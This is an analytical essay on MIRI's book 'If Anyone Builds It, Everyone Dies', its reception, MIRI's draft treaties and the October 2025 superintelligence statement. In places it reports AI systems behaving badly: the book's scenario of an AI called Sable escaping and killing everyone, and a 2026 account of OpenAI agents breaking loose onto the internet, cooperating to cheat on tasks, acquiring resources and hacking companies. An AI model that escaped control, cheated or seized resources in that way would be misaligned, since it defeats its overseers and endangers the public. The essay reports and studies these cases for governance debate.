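Yudkowsky and Soares build their case as a chain of claims. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, August 2025), written separately from the book, sets out a very similar chain.

The argument starts from the point that engineers grow AI systems and cannot determine their goals by inspecting them. A very capable system will still have goals, because succeeding at long, hard tasks requires steering toward an outcome despite obstacles. A chess program, for example, defends its queen even though nobody designed it to like queens.

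Those goals will probably differ from the ones the trainers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food. This gave people a taste for sweetness, and they later invented sucralose, which is sweet but has almost no calories. Someone who knew only what evolution rewarded would not have predicted this. Similarly, an AI rewarded for being helpful might come to want something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training, and pursue it by other means once it had more options.

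AI progress also doesn't stop at the human level. Bensinger and colleagues point out that in about a year, Go programs went from never having beaten the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

A superintelligence that wanted something else would therefore win a conflict with humanity. Duncan Sabien of MIRI explains this with Stockfish, a chess program that anyone can predict will win, even though nobody can predict its moves. In the middle of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about how an AI called Sable might escape and kill everyone, but their argument doesn't depend on events happening that way.

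Yudkowsky and Soares compare building a superintelligence with launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

In the publisher's description of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares call superintelligence "a global suicide bomb" and demand an immediate halt. If superintelligence would kill whoever builds it, no country gains by building it first, and the United States and China have the same reason to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide agreement, and MIRI published a draft treaty with the book.

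Yudkowsky and Soares do not want to give up superintelligence forever, which MIRI has called an enormous tragedy. But they think humans should not try to solve alignment with their present abilities. They would prefer that people first enhance their own intelligence, for example by uploading minds to computers, and leave alignment to their smarter successors. This condition is much harder to meet than that of HIC, the grassroots group that wants strong scientific evidence of control.

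The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses near-certainty, which is hard to reach through a chain of claims. Suppose a reader gives an 80% chance to each of four claims, assuming the ones before it are true: that present methods will lead to superintelligence, that it will have goals its makers did not intend, that those goals will be incompatible with human survival, and that nobody will be able to stop it. The chance that all four are true is about 41%, far below what the title implies but well above the 10% risk over 20 years that Geoffrey Hinton once called a reasonable number. No regulator would license a power station that had even a 10% chance of killing everybody, so a reader can reject the book's near-certainty and still want a halt. The size of the risk matters more for deciding how long a halt should last and how much medicine and wealth people should give up for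 it.

### Selling the book

Soares announced the book in May 2025, four months before it came out. Preorders count toward the first week's sales, which decide whether a book becomes a bestseller, so MIRI tried to get as many as it could. It invited people who preordered to two online events, one of them a conversation between Soares and the popular blogger Tim Urban, and ran a competition to design advertisements. When the book came out, MIRI published discussion questions for reading groups, offered copies to some of them, and asked supporters to post reviews on Amazon and buy extra copies as Christmas presents.

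Before publication, a reader who had followed one of the question-and-answer sessions estimated preorders at about 5,000 and thought another 20,000 would take the book to number one. It did not reach number one, but MIRI reports that it placed eighth and seventh on the New York Times bestseller list shortly after release. MIRI's reviews of the campaign give no sales total, and a list position mainly shows how a book sold in one week relative to its rivals. By December 2025, MIRI had spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book had earned.

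MIRI also gathered endorsements from people whom national security officials might trust, including a retired three-star general, several former directors on the White House National Security Council and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. MIRI had expected few people to endorse a book with such a blunt title, and in *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* it admitted that it might have underestimated how many would.

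Some of the endorsements are weaker than they look. Yoshua Bengio called the book "a thought-provoking scenario" that helps bring critical risks to light, and the Yale computer scientist Joan Feigenbaum recommended it to anyone who wants to take part in the debate about regulating AI. Neither wrote that superintelligence would kill everyone. Fiona Hill, a former senior director at the National Security Council, went further than either, calling the book "an eloquent and urgent plea" to step back from self-annihilation. Two others on the release-day list, Vitalik Buterin and Jaan Tallinn, are MIRI donors.

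The New York Times profiled Yudkowsky, and The Atlantic ran an edited excerpt from the second chapter of the book. Yudkowsky and Soares both appeared on CNN, ABC and Steve Bannon's *War Room* within a week of publication. They also talked to Ezra Klein, Sam Harris and Hank Green. MIRI counts millions of views for these interviews, so many more people probably watched them than read the book.

MIRI published a long online supplement to the book that addresses objections chapter by chapter. Bourgon, Soares and the institute's governance researchers also met policymakers. In late November, Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. Aaron Scher, one of the researchers, spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about how countries could verify an agreement on AI.

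### Critics and replies

Journalists' reactions to the book were polarised, as MIRI says. The Wikipedia article on the book quotes the Guardian's nonfiction books editor, David Shariatmadari, who found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought that anyone who cares about the future should read it. Stephen Marche, in The New York Times, compared the book to a Scientology manual, and reading it to being stuck in a room with irritating students on their first mushroom trip. MIRI had expected some of this, and accepted in its 2024 strategy that speaking bluntly might lose it some credibility in the short term.

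Clara Collier's review in Asterisk, a magazine with many readers who worry about AI, was more damaging because Collier engaged with the argument. Collier found the book less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined AI that programmers would write by hand, and for years he doubted that neural networks had much potential. He admitted his mistake after neural networks succeeded, but Collier complained that he and Soares still "come to the exact same conclusions they always have". Collier also thought that growing AI rather than writing it by hand might make it safer, because today's best systems learn from human-written text and may absorb human values from it.

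Sabien replied in a forum discussion of MIRI's fundraiser. He said that Yudkowsky's case never depended on how engineers would build superintelligence, since a system powerful enough to end all wars would be very hard to make safe however it worked. He added that growing the system makes this harder, because its makers understand it less. On human text, he referred Collier to the supplement, which argues roughly that learning to predict what people will write is different from wanting what they want.

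Sabien's answer defends Yudkowsky's consistency, but it is hard to reconcile with Sabien's claim that current systems were bearing out MIRI's predictions about deception and hacking. If the argument holds for any kind of AI, the behaviour of today's systems is weak evidence of whether it is true. If deception and hacking do count as evidence for the argument, then good behaviour has to count against it.

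*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that MIRI's story can't be tested against evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, so they have an obvious interest in whether MIRI is right. Events in 2026 allow a partial test. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, got onto the internet, cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and by July were hacking other companies. This is good evidence that training produces goals nobody intended. It is much weaker evidence that people would lose a conflict with AI, because OpenAI was still able to shut the agents down. MIRI would reply that we should expect shutdowns to work until the first system that people can't shut down.

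William MacAskill, a philosopher who takes extinction risk seriously, called the book disappointing in a short online review. He thought that its comparison with evolution was weak, that it assumed a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and that it confused AI with somewhat wrong goals and AI with catastrophically wrong ones. A commenter on the fundraiser similarly suggested to Sabien that an AI might win and then make a deal with humanity, or might want nothing at all and remain a tool. Sabien answered that people should be careful about relying on what they can imagine, and that much of MIRI's work is finding out where such hopes fail.

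That isn't enough to support the title, which would require ruling out every one of these better outcomes, whereas a critic needs only one that is fairly likely. On policy, the burden shifts to anyone who wants companies to go ahead. They have to show that the better outcomes are likely enough to bet everyone's life on, not just possible.

The certainty may also be risky for MIRI. In 2024 a reader warned that if alignment research appeared to make progress, real or not, MIRI would lose too much credibility to switch to another message. Another reader replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. That policy is honest, but the loss of credibility could spread to other groups that want a ban for more modest reasons, such as the lack of any consensus on how to build superintelligence safely.

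Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, helped to publicise the book, though he remarked that its authors had "reached new heights of unambivalence". He supports a global pause. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander opposes a strategy that relies mainly on persuading people at AI companies to stop on their own and raise the alarm. Mowshowitz disagrees with him but thinks the practical difference is smaller than it looks. MIRI's position on this question is closer to Alexander's than its tone suggests, since its main demand has always been an agreement that binds everyone.

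### Keeping the audience in 2026

MIRI's communications team grew from 5 people to 13 by March 2026. The previous December, MIRI had expected to produce less new material and to help others who were raising the alarm. It did help others when the documentary *The AI Doc* opened in March, urging supporters to buy tickets and offering possible financial help to people who wanted to hire a whole cinema. MIRI's only part in the film was interviews with two of its staff. The film sold about 80,000 tickets in ten days, which MIRI acknowledged was short of a critical mass.

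But MIRI also started producing far more of its own material. AI StopWatch, the news service it announced in June, publishes every day and covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that readers drawn by the other subjects will also read its views on the long-term danger. In 2024, it planned instead to win people over by giving them the full message straight away. The new approach may well work better, since the public cares more about jobs than about extinction, but MIRI will find it harder to tell how many of its readers agree with it about superintelligence.

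MIRI has also moved closer to protest. It told its subscribers about marches in San Francisco in March and July. Soares planned to speak at the March one, where organisers wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise to pause if every other major lab did.

By June readers could buy the book in seven languages besides English, including Japanese and Korean, and MIRI expected a Mandarin edition later in the year. That edition may matter more than the others, because no treaty would work without China. On the book's first anniversary, in September, the authors gave away 1,000 e-books. The day before, the news site Zeteo had published Soares's *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), the first of a pair of essays. The second was to be by the technology critic Paris Marx, who doubts such warnings.

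### What the book changed

Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman, held up a copy of the book at a hearing in January 2026. The next month he cited it when he announced legislation to keep AI controllable. MIRI welcomed this but thought a domestic bill could not replace international coordination.

Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers briefed Bernie Sanders early in 2026, and he published a video of the meeting. On 30 April he hosted an online forum on the existential threat of AI, and in September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence. This is the clearest link between Yudkowsky and Soares and a proposed law, although Sanders heard from many experts and the briefing may have influenced him more than the book did.

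Several members of Congress have told MIRI that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. This is weak evidence that it did, because they had little reason to say anything else. García Martínez learned to discount similar compliments in London.

There is little polling on how the campaign affected public opinion. According to MIRI, a survey of the audience before and after Soares's 2026 talk at Harvard suggested that he had changed some minds. But people who attend such a talk are unusually interested in the subject, and a survey taken right afterwards can't show whether they still agreed a month later. A better test would survey a random sample of people, send half of them the book, and ask the same questions again after six months.

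Donations are another rough measure. At the end of 2025, three months after the book came out, MIRI sought $4.4 million from the public and raised about $1.8 million. It counted about 350 donors. The 195 new donors gave about $685,000, or 38% of the money. That is a small number of new donors for a bestseller that millions of people had heard about, though most readers of any book give nothing to its authors' employer.

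The more important question is whether understanding leads to action. MIRI wrote in its 2024 strategy that policymakers would pass strong enough laws "if and only if" they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. It is plausible that they wouldn't pass such laws without understanding this, because nobody would give up so much without a very strong reason, but it is doubtful that understanding would be enough. *AI Ethics*, a summary from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares put incentives first among the reasons AI companies carry on. The heads of those companies have known the argument for years, and some have publicly warned of extinction. Politicians also have elections to win and rivals abroad to worry about, and reading a book doesn't remove those incentives.

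Statements by Sanders and MIRI support the doubt. Sanders said at his forum, seven months after the book came out, that there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate. MIRI wrote in December 2025 that it "remains to be seen" how much its conversations with policymakers would turn into action.

By the autumn of 2026 more people in power were talking about a halt. In June Anthropic had said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development. That autumn MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun, and attributed this to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, calls for a slowdown from AI chief executives and employees, and a series of incidents in which AI systems had gone rogue. It did not mention the book. People who had read the book may have understood those incidents sooner than others, but it took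 the incidents to start the conversation.

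## MIRI's draft treaties

Governments that decided to stop superintelligence would need a text to sign and a way to check on one another. MIRI has written two such texts. It published the first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website in September 2025. Two months later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from its technical governance team published a heavily revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the Agreement).

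Before MIRI wrote either draft, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI had co-written a proposal for a treaty built around a global compute cap, which would ban training any AI system with more than an agreed amount of computation. MIRI's drafts contain a similar cap and mostly describe how to enforce it.

Both drafts define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", a higher threshold than the British or American bill sets. Inspectors could not safely test whether a system had reached that threshold, but they would not need to, because both drafts treat any unauthorised training above the cap as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company could not avoid a violation by arguing that its model would be harmless.

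### Who would be in charge

The book's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency, modelled on the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Every member state would have a vote in the agency's conference. A 15-seat council would take most decisions by majority. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected countries.

Scher and colleagues replaced this with a council of two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree on everything. A Coalition Technical Body of experts would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. Other countries could join the Agreement, and some might later join the council.

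| | Book's treaty | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 countries, mostly by majority | United States and China, by consensus |
| Medium-sized training runs | Developer reports the run; 30 days of silence from the agency counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Majority of the council | United States and China must both agree |
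| Restricted research | Any improvement to the methods behind frontier models, and all AI research outside machine learning | Research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine the checks |
| Amendments | Every member must accept | United States and China agree between themselves |

The change was sensible because the two countries lead the world in AI, and neither is likely to let a committee outvote it on its most valuable technology. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If America and China both stopped but other countries continued, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

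A drawback of the Agreement is that neither the United States nor China can force an inspection on the other. If American satellites spotted a building in western China that looked like an undeclared data centre, eight of the fifteen council members could order an inspection under the book's treaty, but under the Agreement China could refuse one. The United States would learn something from the refusal, but it would then have to rely on its own spies, and its remaining options would be sanctions, sabotage and force.

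### Limits on training

The Agreement sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use. Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP (ten billion trillion) without reporting it.

For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size. It could not start until an American and a Chinese inspector had both approved the run in person. It could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if the model did something worrying. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned, though the technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

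A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the Agreement. By mid-2025, developers had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP on between 50 and 100 models, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't recall the released models, but they can try to stop people from improving them much.

The main cap was low even when Scher and colleagues chose it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, and OpenAI had used about 5 × 10²⁴ to train a model that it gave away. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do rather than the size of its training run, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and operations are fairly easy to count.

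### Finding the chips

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Under the Agreement, inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered building.

Existing chips are harder to control. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to move into a registered and monitored facility, although large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of chips that moved would keep ownership and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private citizens would have to register anything. MIRI's *Summary* of the Agreement compares such a cluster to one that a well-funded university laboratory might own.

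The largest cluster that someone could legally keep unregistered therefore has 16 H100s. Each can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and Scher and colleagues assume that a developer gets half of this in practice, so sixteen chips would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, the cluster would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² operations in about 7.3 days, the limit on retraining old models in 73 days, and the main cap in two years.

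Someone with half a million dollars could thus break the reporting rule within days, but would have to run the machines for two years to break the ban. Larger clusters would take much less time. The table's last column gives the date by which Scher and colleagues expect the authorities to have found a cluster of each size.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP (needs approval) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (banned above this) | Found by |
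|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Article V gives countries 120 days to register every cluster over the limit, but the appendix schedule gives them until the second year to find clusters of between 16 and 100 chips. A cluster of 99 chips would reach 10²⁴ in about four months, so a run started on the day the Agreement took effect could finish more than a year before the authorities were due to find the cluster. Scher and colleagues want countries to start looking before the Agreement takes effect, but mainly for clusters of over 1,000 chips.

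To find hidden data centres, governments could demand sales records from chip makers, interview the technicians who install cooling systems, and pose as buyers on the black market. Satellites can spot a data centre with more than 10,000 H100 chips from its size, heat and power lines. Inspectors might also have to visit aluminium smelters, which use about as much electricity as such a data centre and could hide one.

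### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors in a registered building would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model for its users). The Agreement allows inference with existing models, so people could keep using their current chatbots. With 2025 methods, chips had to exchange far more data with one another during training than during inference. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between chips, which would make large training runs impractical but leave the chatbots working.

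Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun a sample of an operator's declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Chips that could report on their own use would make most of these visits unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues think secure versions are two to five years away.

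The rules would be gentler for military and intelligence data centres, where foreign inspectors would have less access. No government would sign without some such concession. But these would also be the easiest places to hide a secret project.

### Banned research

A limit on computing power stops working if researchers learn to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a job that takes 16 chips two years today would take eight months next year and 81 days the year after. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

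The Agreement would restrict four kinds of research: better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods of spreading training across many unmonitored sites, better ways of making AI chips, and better chip designs. A division of the technical body would decide which projects could continue under supervision and which would be banned. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Researchers could still work on medical diagnosis, climate models and other specific applications.

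To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do this research, track their employment, and place auditors in former AI companies. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. Anyone who reported a violation could claim asylum abroad, along with their family.

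Detecting banned research is the weakest part of the scheme. The researcher's home country may supervise the interviews, so a Chinese scientist might have to report a violation to an American official while a Chinese official listened. Small teams are also hard to detect. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and Scher and colleagues concede that work on entirely new kinds of AI might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers.

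### Refusing, leaving and ending

Countries that stayed out of the Agreement could not buy AI chips or chipmaking machines from members. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII would allow members to sabotage the project with cyber-attacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

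A member could leave with 12 months' notice, during which it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machinery. It could still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. A small country might comply, but it is hard to imagine the United States giving up its data centres because it had lost faith in a treaty, or anyone being able to force it to.

In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless America and China approved it. The ban has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of success lasting years, experts agree that their methods work, and the world has a closely monitored project to build superintelligence carefully. They expect this could take decades.

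Some AI companies hope to solve alignment much faster by having AI do the research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and that systems that are capable enough may be too dangerous to rely on. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't want governments to plan on that being enough.

### The limits in December 2026

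In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that they believed the Agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence "if implemented today". The abstract still contained that sentence when they published the work in conference proceedings in July 2026. They warned that progress in AI could weaken the Agreement and that governments did not yet have the will to adopt it.

They compared the cap with the best models of August 2025, sixteen months ago. If efficiency has tripled each year since then, as their trend suggests, it has risen by a factor of 3^(4/3), or about 4.3. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP now would therefore be about as good as one that took 4.3 × 10²⁴ then, which puts it between DeepSeek's R1 and the model that OpenAI gave away. People have been able to download both for over a year without disaster, so the cap still looks safe by this rough measure. To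 keep it as strict as it was in August 2025, however, governments would have to lower it to about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen chips could reach that in five and a half months, compared with two years for 10²⁴.

The estimate is sensitive to the efficiency trend, which comes from a 2024 study. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year instead, a run at the cap today would match a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ in August 2025. Only about 30 models were over 10²⁵ that year.

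Existing models are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues allowed people to keep running them because, in August 2025, they did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. They also wrote that once AI can do a substantial part of AI research, governments would need to control inference as well as training, which would require much more intrusive checks. AI is closer to that point now that the best models can do a day's skilled programming on their own. If the Agreement took effect now as written, companies could keep running thousands of copies of these models. Inspectors would have to check that none of them was doing banned research, which is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new model.

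### The arms control precedents

Scher and colleagues cite an older treaty as precedent for nearly every article. They say these precedents show that countries can adopt such rules, but not that the rules will work.

Some of the parallels are close. In 1922 the Washington Naval Treaty required the leading naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, so rivals sometimes accept limits below what they already have. Under START I, signed in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were, shared data from missile tests, and accepted hundreds of inspections in the first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras.

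The most important difference between the Non-Proliferation Treaty and MIRI's drafts is how much failure each can tolerate. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most people still consider it a success. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single failure would defeat the whole purpose of a treaty banning it.

The rewards for cheating also differ. START I left each side with up to 6,000 deployed warheads, so a country that hid a few dozen more would have gained almost nothing. A country that secretly built a superintelligence, and could control it, might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Nuclear inspectors track materials with few civilian uses, whereas millions of people use AI chips every day through chatbots and other services.

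Even the treaties that worked are less reassuring than Scher and colleagues suggest. Their draft copies its surprise inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no member requested one in that convention's first 25 years. Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, and the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. A halt in AI might have to last longer than either of those agreements did.

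### Objections and replies

Many countries would object to the power the Agreement gives America and China. Either could refuse permission for a medium-sized training run by a French company, and together they could rewrite the rules for everyone. The book's treaty is much fairer. Scher and colleagues would answer that a fair treaty is worth little if the two leading countries refuse to sign it, and they are probably right. But a country like France might refuse to sign on the Agreement's terms. They would still let it buy chips, but that might not last, because the council could limit how many chips the world makes.

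Surveillance is a related worry, since governments would monitor data centres and track scientists' jobs. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse for freedom, because it could leave a superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. This argument works only if those people could control it, which MIRI thinks very unlikely. It may therefore appeal most to readers who doubt MIRI's main claim. A reader who fears both extinction and tyranny has to weigh a sure increase in surveillance against two uncertain disasters.

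Scher and colleagues defend the right to attack on the grounds that countries already claim it. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They also argue that a clear threat should reduce the need for attacks. Unlike Iran, however, the two countries most able to build superintelligence have nuclear weapons, and a strike on data centres in either could start the kind of war that the treaty is meant to make unnecessary.

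A mistaken attack is also possible, because each member could judge for itself whether the evidence was credible, and the council would review the attack only afterwards. Scher and colleagues mention America's 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent. Five years later, America invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

The restrictions on research would probably face legal challenges in the United States. Scher and colleagues compare them to a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the workings of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the courts settled whether the law violates freedom of speech. AI research involves far more people than bomb design did, and much of it is already public. Scher and colleagues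 dislike the restrictions and argue only that a cap on computing would soon fail without them. Their argument is arithmetically sound, at least while efficiency improves at close to the present rate.

Hiding a small number of chips may be dangerous mainly if someone also discovers much better training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If 1% of the lower figure stayed hidden in one place, those 1,000 chips would reach the cap in 12 days, but the resulting model would be no better than the ones everybody could already use. Training with a hundred times as much computation would take the same chips more than three years, during which an informer or a spy might well find them.

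### Would it be in their interest?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine sceptics' frequent claim that no great power would give up superintelligence. It cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which pointed to a plan by Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence.

A country deciding whether to cheat on a treaty that everyone else is obeying can weigh the expected gain against the expected harm. Let *p* be the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone, *W* the value to the country of being the first to build a safe one, and *X* the harm of extinction. Building it in secret is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pX*. If a government thinks extinction would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, this is true only when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. By this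 calculation, a government that puts the risk at 10%, as many experts do, should comply even if nobody is watching, while one that puts it at 2% should cheat if it can.

A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence anyway would face much of the risk whatever it did, and would also lose the race by holding back. Two governments that were both frightened enough to stop might therefore carry on because neither trusted the other. Inspections would help most in that case, and would do much less to restrain a government that never thought the risk was serious.

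MIRI responds to the lack of political will by arguing that governments often refuse a policy for years and then adopt it quickly. It lists a near miss, a surge of public support, and a better understanding among policymakers as possible triggers. Some policies have followed this pattern, but that is no reason to expect that governments would choose this text over something milder when they did act.

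### If middle powers went first

In defending their $50 million plan, ControlAI's staff said they wanted a few medium-sized countries to open negotiations without waiting for the United States and China. This would suit ControlAI, which has had far more success in Britain and Canada than in the United States.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that has no frontier developer of its own but whose market or regulations give it some influence over how companies deploy their models. A ban on superintelligence in these countries would not stop anyone, because nobody is building it there. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind is based in London.

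A few of them could do more by withholding supplies. ASML is Dutch, and the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. But an embargo would act slowly, because companies could keep using their existing chips for several years. The Dutch government already prevents ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, so an embargo on everyone would mainly hurt American companies and their suppliers, and might let China take the lead. Both the Netherlands and South Korea also depend on America for their defence.

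Middle powers would be more useful as organisers. They could pay for research on verification, which both superpowers would need but have little reason to share, and provide inspectors whom both might accept. Scher and colleagues mention moving important data centres to third countries, which could confiscate them if America or China abandoned the deal. Unlike an embargo, none of this would require a middle power to threaten a superpower, but America and China would still decide whether to stop.

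### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments started to talk in autumn 2026. Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September and urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Two days later, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the countries had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety.

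The name of the dialogue is misleading. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had decided to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" as the general term for the technology. They had not necessarily discussed AI that outperforms all humans, let alone a ban on it. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought that the two countries shared a risk but were still competing.

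Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On the 20th the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained how the agreement would work, and Washington was tightening its ban on Chinese companies at the same time.

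Scher and colleagues had sketched a six-stage path that America and China might follow. In the first stage, the two leaders would publicly renounce certain uses of AI, such as being the first to attack power grids or hospitals with it, and each country would start tracking its own chips. In the second, they would open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems, and warn each other before very large training runs. They would negotiate limits on training in the third stage and bring the Agreement into force in the fourth. The last two stages cover the research needed to make superintelligence safe and the eventual decision to build it.

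By that measure, the autumn's results cover part of the first stage and one item from the second. Bessent's account resembles the promises about military uses, and the safety channel resembles the secure lines. Reports of the two meetings do not mention tracking chips, exchanging data on models, giving notice of training runs or any limit on training. Even if a general approved every strike that an AI system proposed, a company in the same country could still train a superintelligence, so a fully verified promise on military decisions would not address MIRI's main worry.

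## The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025

Neither superpower will sign a treaty like MIRI's unless its leaders think people want one. To show that many people did, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a one-sentence, 30-word statement on 22 October 2025, a month before MIRI published the Agreement, and invited anyone who agreed to sign it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Governments would lift it only with "strong public buy-in", and only once most scientists agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. FLI says in a preamble that it wants to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. An opinion is common knowledge when the people who hold it know that others do too, so nobody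 has to worry about being the only one to say it. García Martínez had met the same worry in Westminster, where the first few signatures were the hardest to get.

### What the conditions would require

The scientific condition requires scientists to agree that developers will build superintelligence safely, not just that somebody could. If researchers found a reliable method but one company refused to use it, the condition would not be met. People would also have to be able to control the superintelligence. One that looked after everyone but took no orders might be safe, but the ban would stay because people could not control it.

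FLI does not say who counts as a scientist, how many would have to agree, or who would announce the agreement. Climate scientists have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to report what they agree on. A ban would need a similar body, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would fight over who sat on it.

Public buy-in is even harder to define. FLI could mean the American public or everyone, and the measure could be a referendum, a legislative vote or a run of favorable polls. The public could also refuse after the scientists were satisfied, for example because people wanted to keep their jobs. FLI's preamble includes such concerns, listing economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom among the dangers and extinction last, so a person can sign without believing that AI will kill anyone.

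Companies can try to win public support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, remembers hearing there that "we need to sell the public on AGI" (AI that matches human ability across the board), because otherwise people would be angry and would not let the company build it. An advertising campaign could win public buy-in for something dangerous, which is a good reason to require both conditions.

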